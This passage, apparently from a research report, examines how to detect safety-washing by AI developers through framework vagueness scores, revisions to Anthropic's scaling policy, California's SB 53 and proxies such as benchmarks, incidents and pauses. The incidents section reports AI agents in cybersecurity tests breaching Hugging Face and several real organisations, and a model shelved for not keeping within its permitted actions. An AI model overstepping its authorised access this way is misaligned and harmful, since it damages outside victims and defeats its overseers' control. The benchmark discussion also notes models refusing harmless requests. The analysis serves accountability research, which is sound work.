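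Deciding whether a particular company is greenwashing takes evidence like that in the Tyson case. The plaintiffs compared Tyson's net-zero pledge with the little it had done to meet it, and the court also considered whether Tyson should have told consumers that current technology couldn't achieve the goal. Under the settlement, Tyson can't make new emissions-reduction claims or repeat old ones for five years unless an expert accepted by both sides verifies them.

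## Scoring the safety commitments of AI developers

AI developers make safety promises that outsiders can rarely check. The main ones are in frontier safety frameworks, where developers explain how they will identify and contain severe risks from their most capable models, such as help with making biological weapons. Researchers can score the wording of these promises much as they score climate commitments, but a vague framework isn't necessarily safety-washing.

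### Safety-washing and AI-washing

Safety-washing means presenting a company, product or research result as safer than it is, or as doing more for safety than it does. People use the word for two practices.

One kind of gap arises when a company claims to do more than it does. For example, a developer might announce that outside experts test every model for six weeks before release, but give them only five days. This is close to greenwashing, and showing it requires evidence of what the company did.

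*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) also describes safety-washing in which developers present gains in general capability as safety research. Suppose a lab reports that its new model scores 80% on a test of truthfulness, up from 70%, and credits its safety team. If a larger model trained without any safety work would also have scored 80%, the team's work added nothing to the score. Users still get a more truthful model, but the safety team doesn't deserve the credit. *Safetywashing* (2024) argues that developers should claim improved safety only when they have made "differential progress", meaning progress beyond what greater capability brings by itself. The paper attributes the problem partly to public relations and partly to people's habit of counting research as safety research when a safety team or a famous safety researcher publishes it.

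AI developers' safety frameworks consist mostly of promises about conduct, so scoring them can help only to identify cases where a company claims to do more than it does. Catching capability gains presented as safety research requires comparing models.

AI-washing is overstating how much AI a company uses. A clothing shop that advertises an "AI stylist" is AI-washing if the stylist is a fixed list of rules, whether or not the shop mentions safety. The developer with the five-day tests does build advanced AI, so it is safety-washing but not AI-washing. A program trained to spot exaggerated claims about technology would therefore miss the safety-washing.

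### How people scored twelve frameworks

The closest existing work to a vagueness index for these texts comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) uses 65 criteria to score the frameworks that twelve companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. For each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion, it gives a score, the relevant quotations, the reasoning and a suggestion for improvement.

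The criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. A criterion scores 0% if the company doesn't mention it, 25% if it gives limited information, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps and 100% for an exemplary one, with a few steps in between. Discretionary language such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". For example, OpenAI and G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, were the only ones to describe outside checks on their safeguards against misuse, but each scored 25% because it left the checks optional.

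Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI (33%), G42 (24%), Meta (21%), Google DeepMind (20%), Microsoft and Amazon (18% each), xAI and NVIDIA (16% each), Magic (11%), Naver (10%) and Cohere (8%). The median was 18%. The researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework.

A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%. Suppose, for example, that there are two criteria of equal weight. One company scores 75% and 0%, and another scores 10% and 50%. Their averages are 37.5% and 30%, but a company that copied the better answer on each criterion would score 62.5%. Stelling and colleagues take the 54% as a sign that companies could promise much more than they do. The figure probably overstates what is achievable, because choosing the highest of twelve scores on each criterion also selects the scorers' most generous judgements.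 Some of the best answers also come from companies that don't build the most capable models, and these companies may find it easier to make promises they will rarely have to act on.

People did all of this scoring. One researcher scored three of the groups and another scored governance. Two more reviewed the results, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained, so the published scores don't show how often the researchers initially disagreed. Small differences in score mean little. If all 65 criteria had equal weight, raising the score on one from 50% to 75% would add about 0.4 points to the total, so three such changes could put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic.

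The scores also measure only whether a company has made a commitment. A company can get credit for defining a danger threshold that is far too high, or for hiring an auditor who knows little about AI. It can also ignore its commitments, and Stelling and colleagues mention one company that appears to have done so. A company with careful internal procedures but a short framework would score badly.

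This explains why Stelling and colleagues' ranking differs from others. They put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta's framework has more explicit commitments. AI Lab Watch, which rates developers' safety practices more broadly, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which covers 33 indicators in six areas, also rates Google DeepMind above Meta. As with environmental ratings, the result depends on what the raters count.

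### Scoring by language model

*Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (2026) tested whether a language model could do this kind of work in place of people. The model and several people scored documents from AI safety initiatives on activities such as safety testing and information sharing. The people mostly agreed with one another, but the model's scores differed from theirs by an average of 1 to 2 points on a 5-point scale.

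How much an average difference of that size matters depends on whether the model still ranks the documents in the same order as people do. Suppose people give three documents 2, 3 and 4 points. A model that gives them 3, 4 and 5 is off by 1 point each time but ranks them correctly, while one that gives them 4, 3 and 2 is off by 1.3 points on average and reverses the order. Anyone who uses a model for this should therefore report how well its ranking matches the human one.

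The researchers suggest that their model did poorly because they gave it no scored examples or detailed scoring rules. Stelling and colleagues published detailed rules, as a checklist for each criterion, and scored examples, with a quotation and a reason for each of their 780 judgements. A model that learned from these would also learn one team's views on good risk management. Automation wouldn't save much work on the frameworks alone, which total a little over 100 pages. It would be more useful for the many earlier versions, blog posts and announcements that nobody has scored.

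### Designing a vagueness index

The SaferAI criteria cover both whether a company promises the right things and whether its promises are precise. A vagueness index would measure only precision. Like the Cheap Talk Index, it would need a rule for choosing texts, a unit of analysis and a set of labels.

The texts should include every version of a company's framework and any companion document to which the company has moved its commitments. Stelling and colleagues left out model cards, the reports that developers publish with each model, because these may describe what a company did once rather than what it will keep doing. It makes sense to leave them out here for the same reason.

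Researchers should score each commitment separately, because one paragraph in a framework may contain several. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has a table that summarises commitments from elsewhere in the policy, so a program that read everything would count them twice. The table also recommends what every developer should do to keep risks low, and Anthropic writes that it can't commit to following these recommendations on its own. A program could easily mistake them for promises. Researchers should list them separately so they can see when a company turns a promise into a recommendation.

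Each commitment then gets six labels.

| Element | Question |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Does the company state when the promise applies, other than by its own judgement? |
| Action | Does it state what it will do? |
| Deadline | Does it state by when, or how often? |
| Responsible person | Does it name the person or team that must act? |
| Outside check | Will someone outside the company verify the action? |
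| Firm wording | Does it write that it will act, and not that it may, aims to or would consider it? |

A promise to do something every year doesn't need a trigger, so labellers should be able to mark an element as not applicable. The score is

vagueness = missing elements / elements that apply

A company's index is the average over its commitments. The firm-wording label has to refer to the action that matters. "We will consider pausing" firmly commits the company to considering a pause, but not to pausing. Counting the word "may" would miss that sentence and would wrongly flag "advanced models may help criminals", which isn't a commitment.

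The examples below show how the index would treat four passages. The first two come from version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, the newest in the company's version log. The other two come from the Amazon and Google DeepMind frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored.

- Review: Anthropic will commission a third party, about once a year, to assess whether it followed the policy's main procedural commitments.
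- Pause: Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to make its models safer, even in cases that its specific commitments don't cover.
- Report: Amazon's evaluation team will report any result above a critical capability threshold to senior leaders, including the chief security officer.
- Update: Google DeepMind's safety cases, its written arguments that a model is safe enough, "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring".

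| | Trigger | Action | Deadline | Person | Outside check | Firm wording | Vagueness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review | n/a | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| Pause | No | Yes | No | No | No | No | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| Report | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| Update | No | Yes | No | No | No | No | 5/6 = 0.83 |

Some of these labels are debatable. Elsewhere in its policy, Anthropic makes a Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for implementing the whole document. If that counted as naming a person for the review, it would count for every other commitment too, and the label would no longer distinguish between them. Someone could also argue that monitoring is a real trigger for Google DeepMind's updates, which would lower that score to 0.67. Labellers need written rules for such cases, and researchers should publish how often two people agree on each label.

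The promise to pause development gets the same score as the promise to update a document, though pausing matters far more. The annual review gets the best score, but Anthropic limits it to checking whether the company followed its procedures, not whether they worked. A company could therefore lower its index by adding precise promises about minor matters, as with the light bulbs in climate reports. Researchers could make this harder by publishing a separate score for each subject, such as pausing, testing, security and governance.

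### Revisions as data

A single score is hard to interpret because companies differ in style and in how much they publish. Comparing two versions of the same commitment removes most of these differences. Safety frameworks are well suited to this comparison because companies revise them often. Anthropic, for example, issued five versions of its framework between February and July 2026.

Stelling and colleagues made such comparisons for two companies. In February 2025, xAI committed to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in certain emergencies, but in August it wrote only "we may notify". The edit removes the deadline and the firm wording, which raises that commitment's vagueness by 2/6, or 0.33, if all six elements apply. Google DeepMind had named three internal councils that would oversee decisions, but later referred only to an "appropriate governance function". It also changed part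 of one danger threshold from a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress to a substantial acceleration from "historical rates". Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes, but note that a company can simplify its public text while strengthening what it does internally.

Anthropic's change in February 2026 was larger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) pledged that the company wouldn't train or release any model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risks at acceptable levels. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped that pledge and promises to delay development only in certain situations. One is when the company has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument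 that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes that it has a significant lead.

The old pledge and the new promise both score 0.33 on the vagueness index, despite the difference between them. The old pledge has a trigger (a dangerous model), an action (not training or deploying it), a time (until the safeguards are in place) and firm wording. It lacks two of the six elements, a responsible person and an outside check. The new promise has and lacks the same elements. A strict labeller might reject the new trigger because Anthropic itself judges whether the evidence about competitors is clear, which would raise the new promise's score to 0.50. But the same labeller might object to "acceptable levels" in the old pledge.

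The new promise is about as precise as the old one but covers fewer situations. A researcher could show this by listing the situations in which a company might lack adequate safeguards and recording what the company promises in each.

| If safeguards are inadequate and... | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead with a highly capable model | Won't train or deploy | Will delay | Will delay |
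| all competitors with highly capable models have strong safety measures | Won't train or deploy | Will delay until it matches them | Will delay until it matches them |
| neither of these is true | Won't train or deploy, with an exception | No promise to delay | "Would strongly consider" pausing |

Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a footnote in the old policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. A program that scored only the pledge would have missed this exception and overstated the old policy's strength.

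Suppose a reader gives the first two situations a 10% chance each and the third an 80% chance. The share of cases with a firm promise to hold back then falls from as much as 100% to 20%, while the vagueness of the main pledge stays at 0.33. The 80% is invented, and readers can substitute their own number. A full comparison would also record what stayed the same. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards and weakened only its commitments to stronger ones in the future.

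A later edit shows how a promise can become both narrower and more precise. In version 3.0, Anthropic promised to share unredacted reports on its models' risks with all staff who have regular clearance. In version 3.4, it promised to share them with "at least 200" employees. Most labellers would call the new wording more specific because it gives a number, but in a company with thousands of such staff it would cover far fewer people. Anthropic says some of the information is too sensitive to share so widely as the company grows.

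Each revision therefore needs a second label, alongside its vagueness score, for whether the new promise requires more, less or about the same of the company.

### Anthropic's reasons and the reaction

Anthropic's main reason for dropping the pledge was that the overall risk depends on what all developers do. It wrote in version 3.0 that if one company paused while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

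In a post about the change, Anthropic (2026) added three more. Danger thresholds had turned out to be harder to apply than expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. Governments had also moved slowly and were putting competitiveness first. And one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic argues that defining its higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet would have undermined the point of the policy.

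Anthropic replaced the old pledge with a risk report every three to six months and a public list of safety goals, which it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared". Williams and Freund first reacted badly to the new policy but became more positive. They argue that being honest about constraints is better than leaving a commitment in place that the company won't follow, and note that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a costly threshold. But they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks, and that Anthropic still largely evaluates its own work.

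Others considered it a breach of trust. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely believe that it broke its commitments. People also dispute how firm the old pledge was. The original 2023 policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, said that the safety levels "implicitly" required a pause in some circumstances. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic author wrote that the company could always revise the policy, but accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. A commenter on the post recalled employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. If that is right, employees made the strongest claims in conversation, and an index of published documents would miss them.

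The revision weakens the policy, but it may also reduce safety-washing, because a company that never intended to pause alone misleads people less once it drops the pledge. As with Meta's climate goal, withdrawing a promise can narrow the gap between talk and conduct without any change in conduct. Researchers who track revisions should therefore also record whether the company announced and explained the change. Stelling and colleagues contrast Anthropic's published reasoning with the unexplained edits by xAI and Google DeepMind.

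### Vagueness when the science is unsettled

An AI developer may not know how to measure the risks its safety commitments cover, unlike a cement maker that promises to cut its emissions by 40%. If the developer can't measure a risk, a precise promise about it can be worse than a vague one.

In version 3.0, for example, Anthropic set its threshold for automated AI research at the point where a model could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". The sentence contains figures and dates, so most classifiers would label it specific. But readers pointed out that it could refer either to the rate of AI progress or to researchers' productivity, and doubling productivity doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress. Anthropic clarified in April that it meant the rate of progress. In July it revised the threshold again and acknowledged that it had "proven difficult to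 operationalize".

Unsettled science may explain why a company's commitments lack triggers, but it probably doesn't explain why they lack names or outside checks. A company may be unable to say which test result shows that a model is dangerous, but it can still name the person who will decide and the date by which an outsider will review the decision. Researchers should therefore report the six elements separately, so that readers can see which gaps the science might explain.

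The SaferAI scores point to both problems. In risk analysis, which includes setting thresholds, a company that combined its peers' best practices would score 39%, and the median is 17%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that good methods may not exist yet. In governance, the same combination would score 75%, but the median is only 20%. Most companies' frameworks don't include a dedicated executive for AI risk, and seven of the twelve companies score 0% on internal audit, though other industries have used both for decades.

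There are exceptions even in governance. A company might avoid promising external review because few organisations are qualified to do it. This is one of Anthropic's reasons for treating external review of its risk reports as an experiment.

### Too few companies for the usual statistics

Only twelve companies had published a framework when Stelling and colleagues did their study, whereas Bingler and colleagues had 14,584 annual reports. With twelve observations, a correlation between vagueness and some outcome has to be about 0.58 or stronger to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Weaker correlations could be real but would usually go undetected.

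Scoring every version of a document would add observations, but the versions are largely copies of each other. Different companies' frameworks aren't fully independent either, since many companies modeled theirs on Anthropic's. If Anthropic drops a promise and three other companies follow, the data will contain four changes that may all have the same cause.

Companies that publish no framework get no score. Six companies, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had promised a framework at the Seoul summit but hadn't published one, and DeepSeek and Alibaba had neither promised nor published one. An average score for the published frameworks would leave out all eight, so researchers should report how many developers are missing alongside the scores.

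Because there are so few frameworks, a researcher can read every one and check every label, which nobody could do with thousands of climate reports. An index is then more useful for making sure the researcher asks the same questions of each company than for ranking the companies.

### When a company can be fined for breaking its own framework

California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation. They hope the fines will bring companies' practices closer to their promises, but the fines also give companies a reason to promise less.

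Suppose a developer has 20 precise commitments and a 5% chance of breaking each one in a given year. If every breach brought the maximum fine, its expected fines would be 20 × 0.05 × $1 million = $1 million a year. It could halve that by changing "will" to "may" in ten of the commitments, without changing anything it does. If all six elements apply to every commitment, its vagueness index would rise by only 10/20 × 1/6, or about 0.08, although half of its promises would no longer bind it.

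For a large developer, $1 million is a small sum, so the publicity from an official violation may matter more. Precise deadlines make such violations easy to find. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished some tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months in its new policy. It said the shorter interval had led to rushed tests, which may well be true. A company that had promised only to test "regularly" would have had no missed deadline to disclose.

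The law also makes the remaining precise promises more credible, because a promise that can lead to a fine isn't cheap talk in the game-theoretic sense. If a company keeps a firm deadline in its framework after its lawyers have considered the fines, readers have better reason to believe that deadline than they had before the law. Average vagueness could therefore rise while the remaining precise promises become more reliable. A researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that the law had made frameworks less informative.

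Companies can also respond by splitting their commitments between documents. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 and states in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it addresses the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate documents. Stelling and colleagues scored the Responsible Scaling Policy because it was more comprehensive. An index based only on that policy could miss the promises most likely to have legal force, while one based only on the compliance framework could miss the most ambitious ones. Researchers should score both documents and report the results separately.

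Researchers could use the six labels to look for the law's effect. Companies trying to limit their legal risk would probably cut mainly deadlines and firm wording, since these make a violation easy to prove. They have less reason to delete a description of the risk or the name of a committee. If the frameworks of developers covered by the law lose deadlines and firm wording while the other elements stay the same, and the frameworks of developers outside the law don't change in this way, the fines are a likely cause. With so few companies, one or two rewrites could determine the result, so researchers would also need to read each edit and any reason the company gave for it.

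## What could stand for performance in AI safety

To calculate a gap score for an AI developer, a researcher would need to measure how safely the developer behaves, but AI safety has no equivalent of emissions. Companies emit greenhouse gases every year, and a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it. The worst harms that AI developers promise to prevent, such as a model-assisted biological attack that kills thousands of people, haven't occurred.

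A clean record is therefore weak evidence of safety. Suppose one developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and another has a 0.1% chance. The first is ten times as dangerous, but the chance that both have clean records after five years is (0.99 × 0.999)⁵, or about 95%.

Developers also hold most of the evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly available products. These sources rarely reveal the exact test conditions, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results. An outsider can estimate a power station's emissions from the coal it burns, but can't work out what an unreleased model can do.

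### Four tests for a proxy

Researchers therefore need a proxy, and a good one would pass four tests:

1. Outsiders can observe it without relying on the developer's word.
2. It means the same thing for every company.
3. A developer can't improve it by talk alone.
4. A better score goes with less harm, or less risk of harm.

Emissions do fairly well on all four, even though companies calculate most of the figures themselves. None of the candidate measures of AI safety does as well. The verdicts in the table are rough judgements.

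| Candidate | Observable? | Comparable? | Safe from talk? | Tied to harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promises kept | Partly | Only if the promises are the same | No | Partly |
| Safety benchmarks | Yes, for released models | Yes, if one team runs them all | Yes | Weakly |
| Tests before and after safeguards | Rarely | Not yet | Yes, if outsiders run them | Yes |
| Incidents | Partly | No | No, because silence helps | Yes |
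| Pauses and shelved releases | If announced | No | Mostly | Indirectly |
| Staff, spending and hiring | Partly | Partly | No, because labels can change | Weakly |
| Outside audits | Only the published summary | Not yet | Yes, with deep access | Yes |
| Expert ratings | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |

### Promises kept

The most direct approach is to check whether developers did what they promised. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies that had signed the same eight commitments in 2023 and 2024. The commitments include testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

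The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, which gave 480 scores. A company got a point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. OpenAI scored highest with 25 of 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). The average was 53%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, but it had signed the commitments only five months before the cut-off, while the others had signed more than a year before it.

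A company that scores 0% may still have kept its promise without publishing any evidence. Eleven companies scored 0% on protecting model weights, and some may have had good reason not to describe their defences. Wang, Huang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The individual scores they report fit 17%.

Some points were also easy to get. Fourteen companies got full marks for watermarking, many of them because they make no audio or image models that would need it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

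The researchers used no leaks or news reports, so that "companies themselves control their scores", which they consider fairer to the companies. But a company could then gain points by writing a blog post about something it already does, so the score partly measures talk. A researcher who subtracted this score from a talk score would be comparing two sets of company publications.

Judging whether a company has kept a promise is hard even with the evidence at hand. Two researchers independently scored all 480 pairs and agreed on 363. That is about halfway between chance and perfect agreement if each awarded the point half the time. They attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording, such as the commitment to "advancing privacy".

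The 16 companies had at least signed the same text, but safety frameworks differ. A developer that makes two easy promises and keeps both scores 100%, while one that makes 40 and keeps 36 scores 90%. Dropping a difficult promise also raises the rate. Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) covers a third-party review that found companies dropping such promises. To keep withdrawals from raising the rate, researchers could list every promise a company has ever made and record withdrawn ones separately.

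### Safety benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Outsiders can run the same benchmark on every released model. The scores don't depend on what companies say about their models, but it is hard to determine what those scores measure.

*Safetywashing* tests whether safety benchmarks mostly measure general capability. For 26 chat models, the researchers combined scores on 12 capability benchmarks into a weighted average, choosing the weights that captured the most variation between models. They then calculated the rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the models, between this score and each safety benchmark. In the table, a positive number means more capable models tended to look safer.

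| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | +0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | +0.81 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | +0.33 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not guessing from stereotypes | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
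| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −0.67 |

A developer could improve its result on ETHICS just by training a larger model, and a developer with a weak model would have an advantage on sycophancy. Researchers could correct for this by comparing each model with others of similar capability. Given the correlation of 0.82 between capability and ETHICS scores, a model one standard deviation above average on capability should score about 0.82 standard deviations above average on ETHICS. If it scored 1.0 standard deviation above average, it would be only 0.18 standard deviations better than expected.

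A low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good, since random numbers would also have a correlation of about zero. The correlation can also depend on which version of a benchmark is used. For BBQ, it is −0.37 on the ambiguous questions and +0.77 on the questions that contain enough information to answer them. *Safetywashing* reports that Google DeepMind has used the second version as a safety measure, although BBQ's designers meant it only as a comparison for the ambiguous questions.

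In later work, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 56 benchmarks on 53 models and analysed the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. Benchmarks for the same safety concept, such as bias or refusal, often ranked the models differently. The benchmarks may still be well made, since "bias" may cover several unrelated tendencies. But a researcher who picked one of them to stand for safety could get a different ranking by picking another.

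One common choice is accuracy on the bias benchmark BBQ, which is often the only bias result companies report for recent commercial models. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy correlates more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. A typical question describes two people who go to the gym and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may get this wrong because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

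Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A developer could get a perfect score for refusing harmful requests with a model that refused everything, so researchers need to report the refusal rate for harmless requests too.

For AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, the choice of benchmark matters at least as much. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models from 2024 and 2025 on three agent-safety benchmarks. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, came first on AgentHarm, which gives agents harmful tasks and measures how much of each they complete. But it came last at recognising harmless behaviour on R-Judge, where models label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. It labelled only 4% of the harmless records as safe.

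The AgentHarm score doesn't distinguish a model that refuses a harmful task from one that tries and fails, so the small model may rank high partly because it lacks the skill to complete the tasks. R-Judge is also flawed, because a program that always answered "unsafe" would get a higher F1 than five of the 21 real models that Wang, Han and colleagues tested on it. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so the program would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, which gives an F1 of 0.69.

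Benchmarks are weakest on the test of harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that 81% cover only risks that the designers had defined in advance, and 79% reduce safety mainly to the share of answers that pass or fail. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harms.

They suggest at least weighting each failure rate by how often users make that kind of request:

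estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of requests

Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm, which make up 0.05% of what users ask, and 84.8% of requests for sexual content, which make up 5.93%. The formula gives about 0.00001 for self-harm and 0.009 for sexual content. (The review prints 0.0012 for sexual content, which doesn't follow from its formula.) The model failed to refuse a request for sexual content about seven times as often as one about self-harm, but by this estimate it would produce sexual content about 800 times as often as self-harm content. The weighted figures still leave out severity, and one answer that encourages a suicide may do more harm than hundreds of explicit stories.

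### Tests before and after safeguards

Another approach is to test a model's dangerous abilities twice, once without safeguards and once with them. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that either result alone can mislead. Here are two invented models that each answer 100 questions about making biological weapons:

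| | Correct answers without safeguards | Correct answers with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 6 |
| Model B | 8 | 6 |

If someone steals model A's weights or finds a way around its safeguards, it becomes far more dangerous than model B, but the results with safeguards alone would make the two models look equally safe. The percentage that the safeguards remove would also be misleading. It is 90% for model A and 25% for model B, which reflects model A's better safeguards but not its greater need for them.

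The two results together can guide decisions. Bowen and colleagues suggest that a model with dangerous abilities and strong refusals might be safe to offer through its developer's own servers, but that the developer shouldn't publish the weights. A model with few dangerous abilities and weak refusals may be safe to release now, but its developer needs better safeguards before building a more capable one.

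This proxy has the clearest link to harm, but outsiders can rarely observe it. When Bowen and colleagues reviewed company reports in early 2025, OpenAI had published detailed results for its o1 model both with and without safeguards. Google had reported results for Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards, and Anthropic had reported them only for a "low-refusal" version of its models, without saying how often that version refused. Outside evaluators mostly tested models with safeguards on, perhaps because companies gave them access only to those versions. Companies may have changed their practices since then.

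Both tests can also make a model look safer than it is. A developer that tests the unprotected model with clumsy instructions may miss some of the model's abilities. A model that resists every known attack may still fail against a new one.

### Incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and coverage by Fortune. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part in the attack.

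Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the tests dated back to April. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, according to Reuters.

These incidents had actual victims, so they bear on harm more directly than a benchmark does. But there is no agreed unit for counting them. Anthropic's July disclosure involves three times as many breached organisations as the Hugging Face attack, but that count ignores the hundreds of agents that worked together against Hugging Face, and their coordination may be more worrying.

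Counting incidents also penalises developers that look for and report them. Suppose two developers each have ten breaches a year, and both disclose the ones they find. One reviews 80% of its agents' records and finds eight breaches. The other reviews 10% and finds one. The more careful developer looks eight times as dangerous, and it could improve its score by reviewing less. A developer that discloses no breaches may have had none, or it may not have checked.

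The Hugging Face attack suggests that counting only incidents discovered by victims or other outsiders would be a partial remedy. A developer can't lower that number by failing to look for incidents. But victims may not know whose model attacked them, and outsiders will notice more incidents from developers whose agents do more work. A fair rate would divide the incidents by the hours the agents ran, which only the developers know.

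### Pauses and shelved releases

An act that costs a developer money is harder to fake than a promise. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped, for two weeks, some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, Axios reported. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced a pause of several weeks in some of its riskier training. In September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was allowed to do.

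These acts are better evidence than a company's statement that it takes safety seriously, but they are hard to score. The OpenAI pauses followed incidents, and a developer that prevented such incidents would have less reason to pause. If researchers gave a point for each pause, they would reward developers for having problems serious enough to require one.

Outsiders also can't tell how much a company lost by pausing. A two-week pause takes up about 4% of a year, but the company might lose much less than that if it used the time for maintenance it had already planned. A company might also shelve a model partly because it was expensive to run, and give safety as the reason.

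Some acts can count both for and against a company's safety performance. Along with its training pause, Anthropic halted cybersecurity tests by outside groups, which reduced the risk of another breach but also reduced outside scrutiny of its models.

Researchers also need to separate what a company chooses to do from what a government orders it to do. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, an AFP report, describes two limits on the release of Anthropic's Mythos model in 2026. In April the company released it only to a handful of trusted organisations, because the model could expose security flaws to criminals. In June the US government blocked the company from releasing it to foreigners for about two weeks. Only the April limit is evidence of what Anthropic does voluntarily.

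Pauses are most useful for checking a specific promise. If a developer has promised to stop training when a test result crosses a threshold, a researcher can ask whether a result crossed it and whether training stopped, which a count of pauses wouldn't show.

### Staff, spending and hiring

Researchers have already used inputs such as hiring to detect AI-washing. Wen and Guo (2026), in *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning*, built a detector for Chinese listed companies. It extracts claims about AI from their reports and compares them with images, videos, patents, job advertisements, research spending and signs of computing equipment.

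The dataset has 88,412 observations, each covering one company in one quarter. The detector's F1 was 0.882 with all the evidence, 0.818 without the patents and other inputs, and 0.657 with text alone. On these figures, outside evidence improves detection a great deal.

The test is partly circular, however. Wen and Guo chose candidates for the label "AI-washing" by selecting companies in the top quarter of their industry for AI talk and the bottom quarter for AI investment. Six experts then reviewed a sample. A detector given investment data can do well by learning this selection rule, even if some of those companies deceived nobody.

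Wen and Guo also compared their labels with decisions by China's securities regulator. They report that 91.3% of confirmed violations had the AI-washing label and that the label's precision was 87.6%. That precision can't apply to the whole dataset, which has 10,972 labelled observations but only 1,247 confirmed violations. Even if every violation had the label, the regulator would have confirmed only about 11% of the labelled observations.

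The method also suits AI-washing better than safety-washing. Advanced AI takes engineers to build, so a lack of them is good evidence against a company's claim to be building it. But a company could employ hundreds of safety researchers and still be wrong that its model is safe. Heavy emitters advertise more environmental jobs than their competitors, and a developer with dangerous models may also hire more safety staff because it has more problems to solve.

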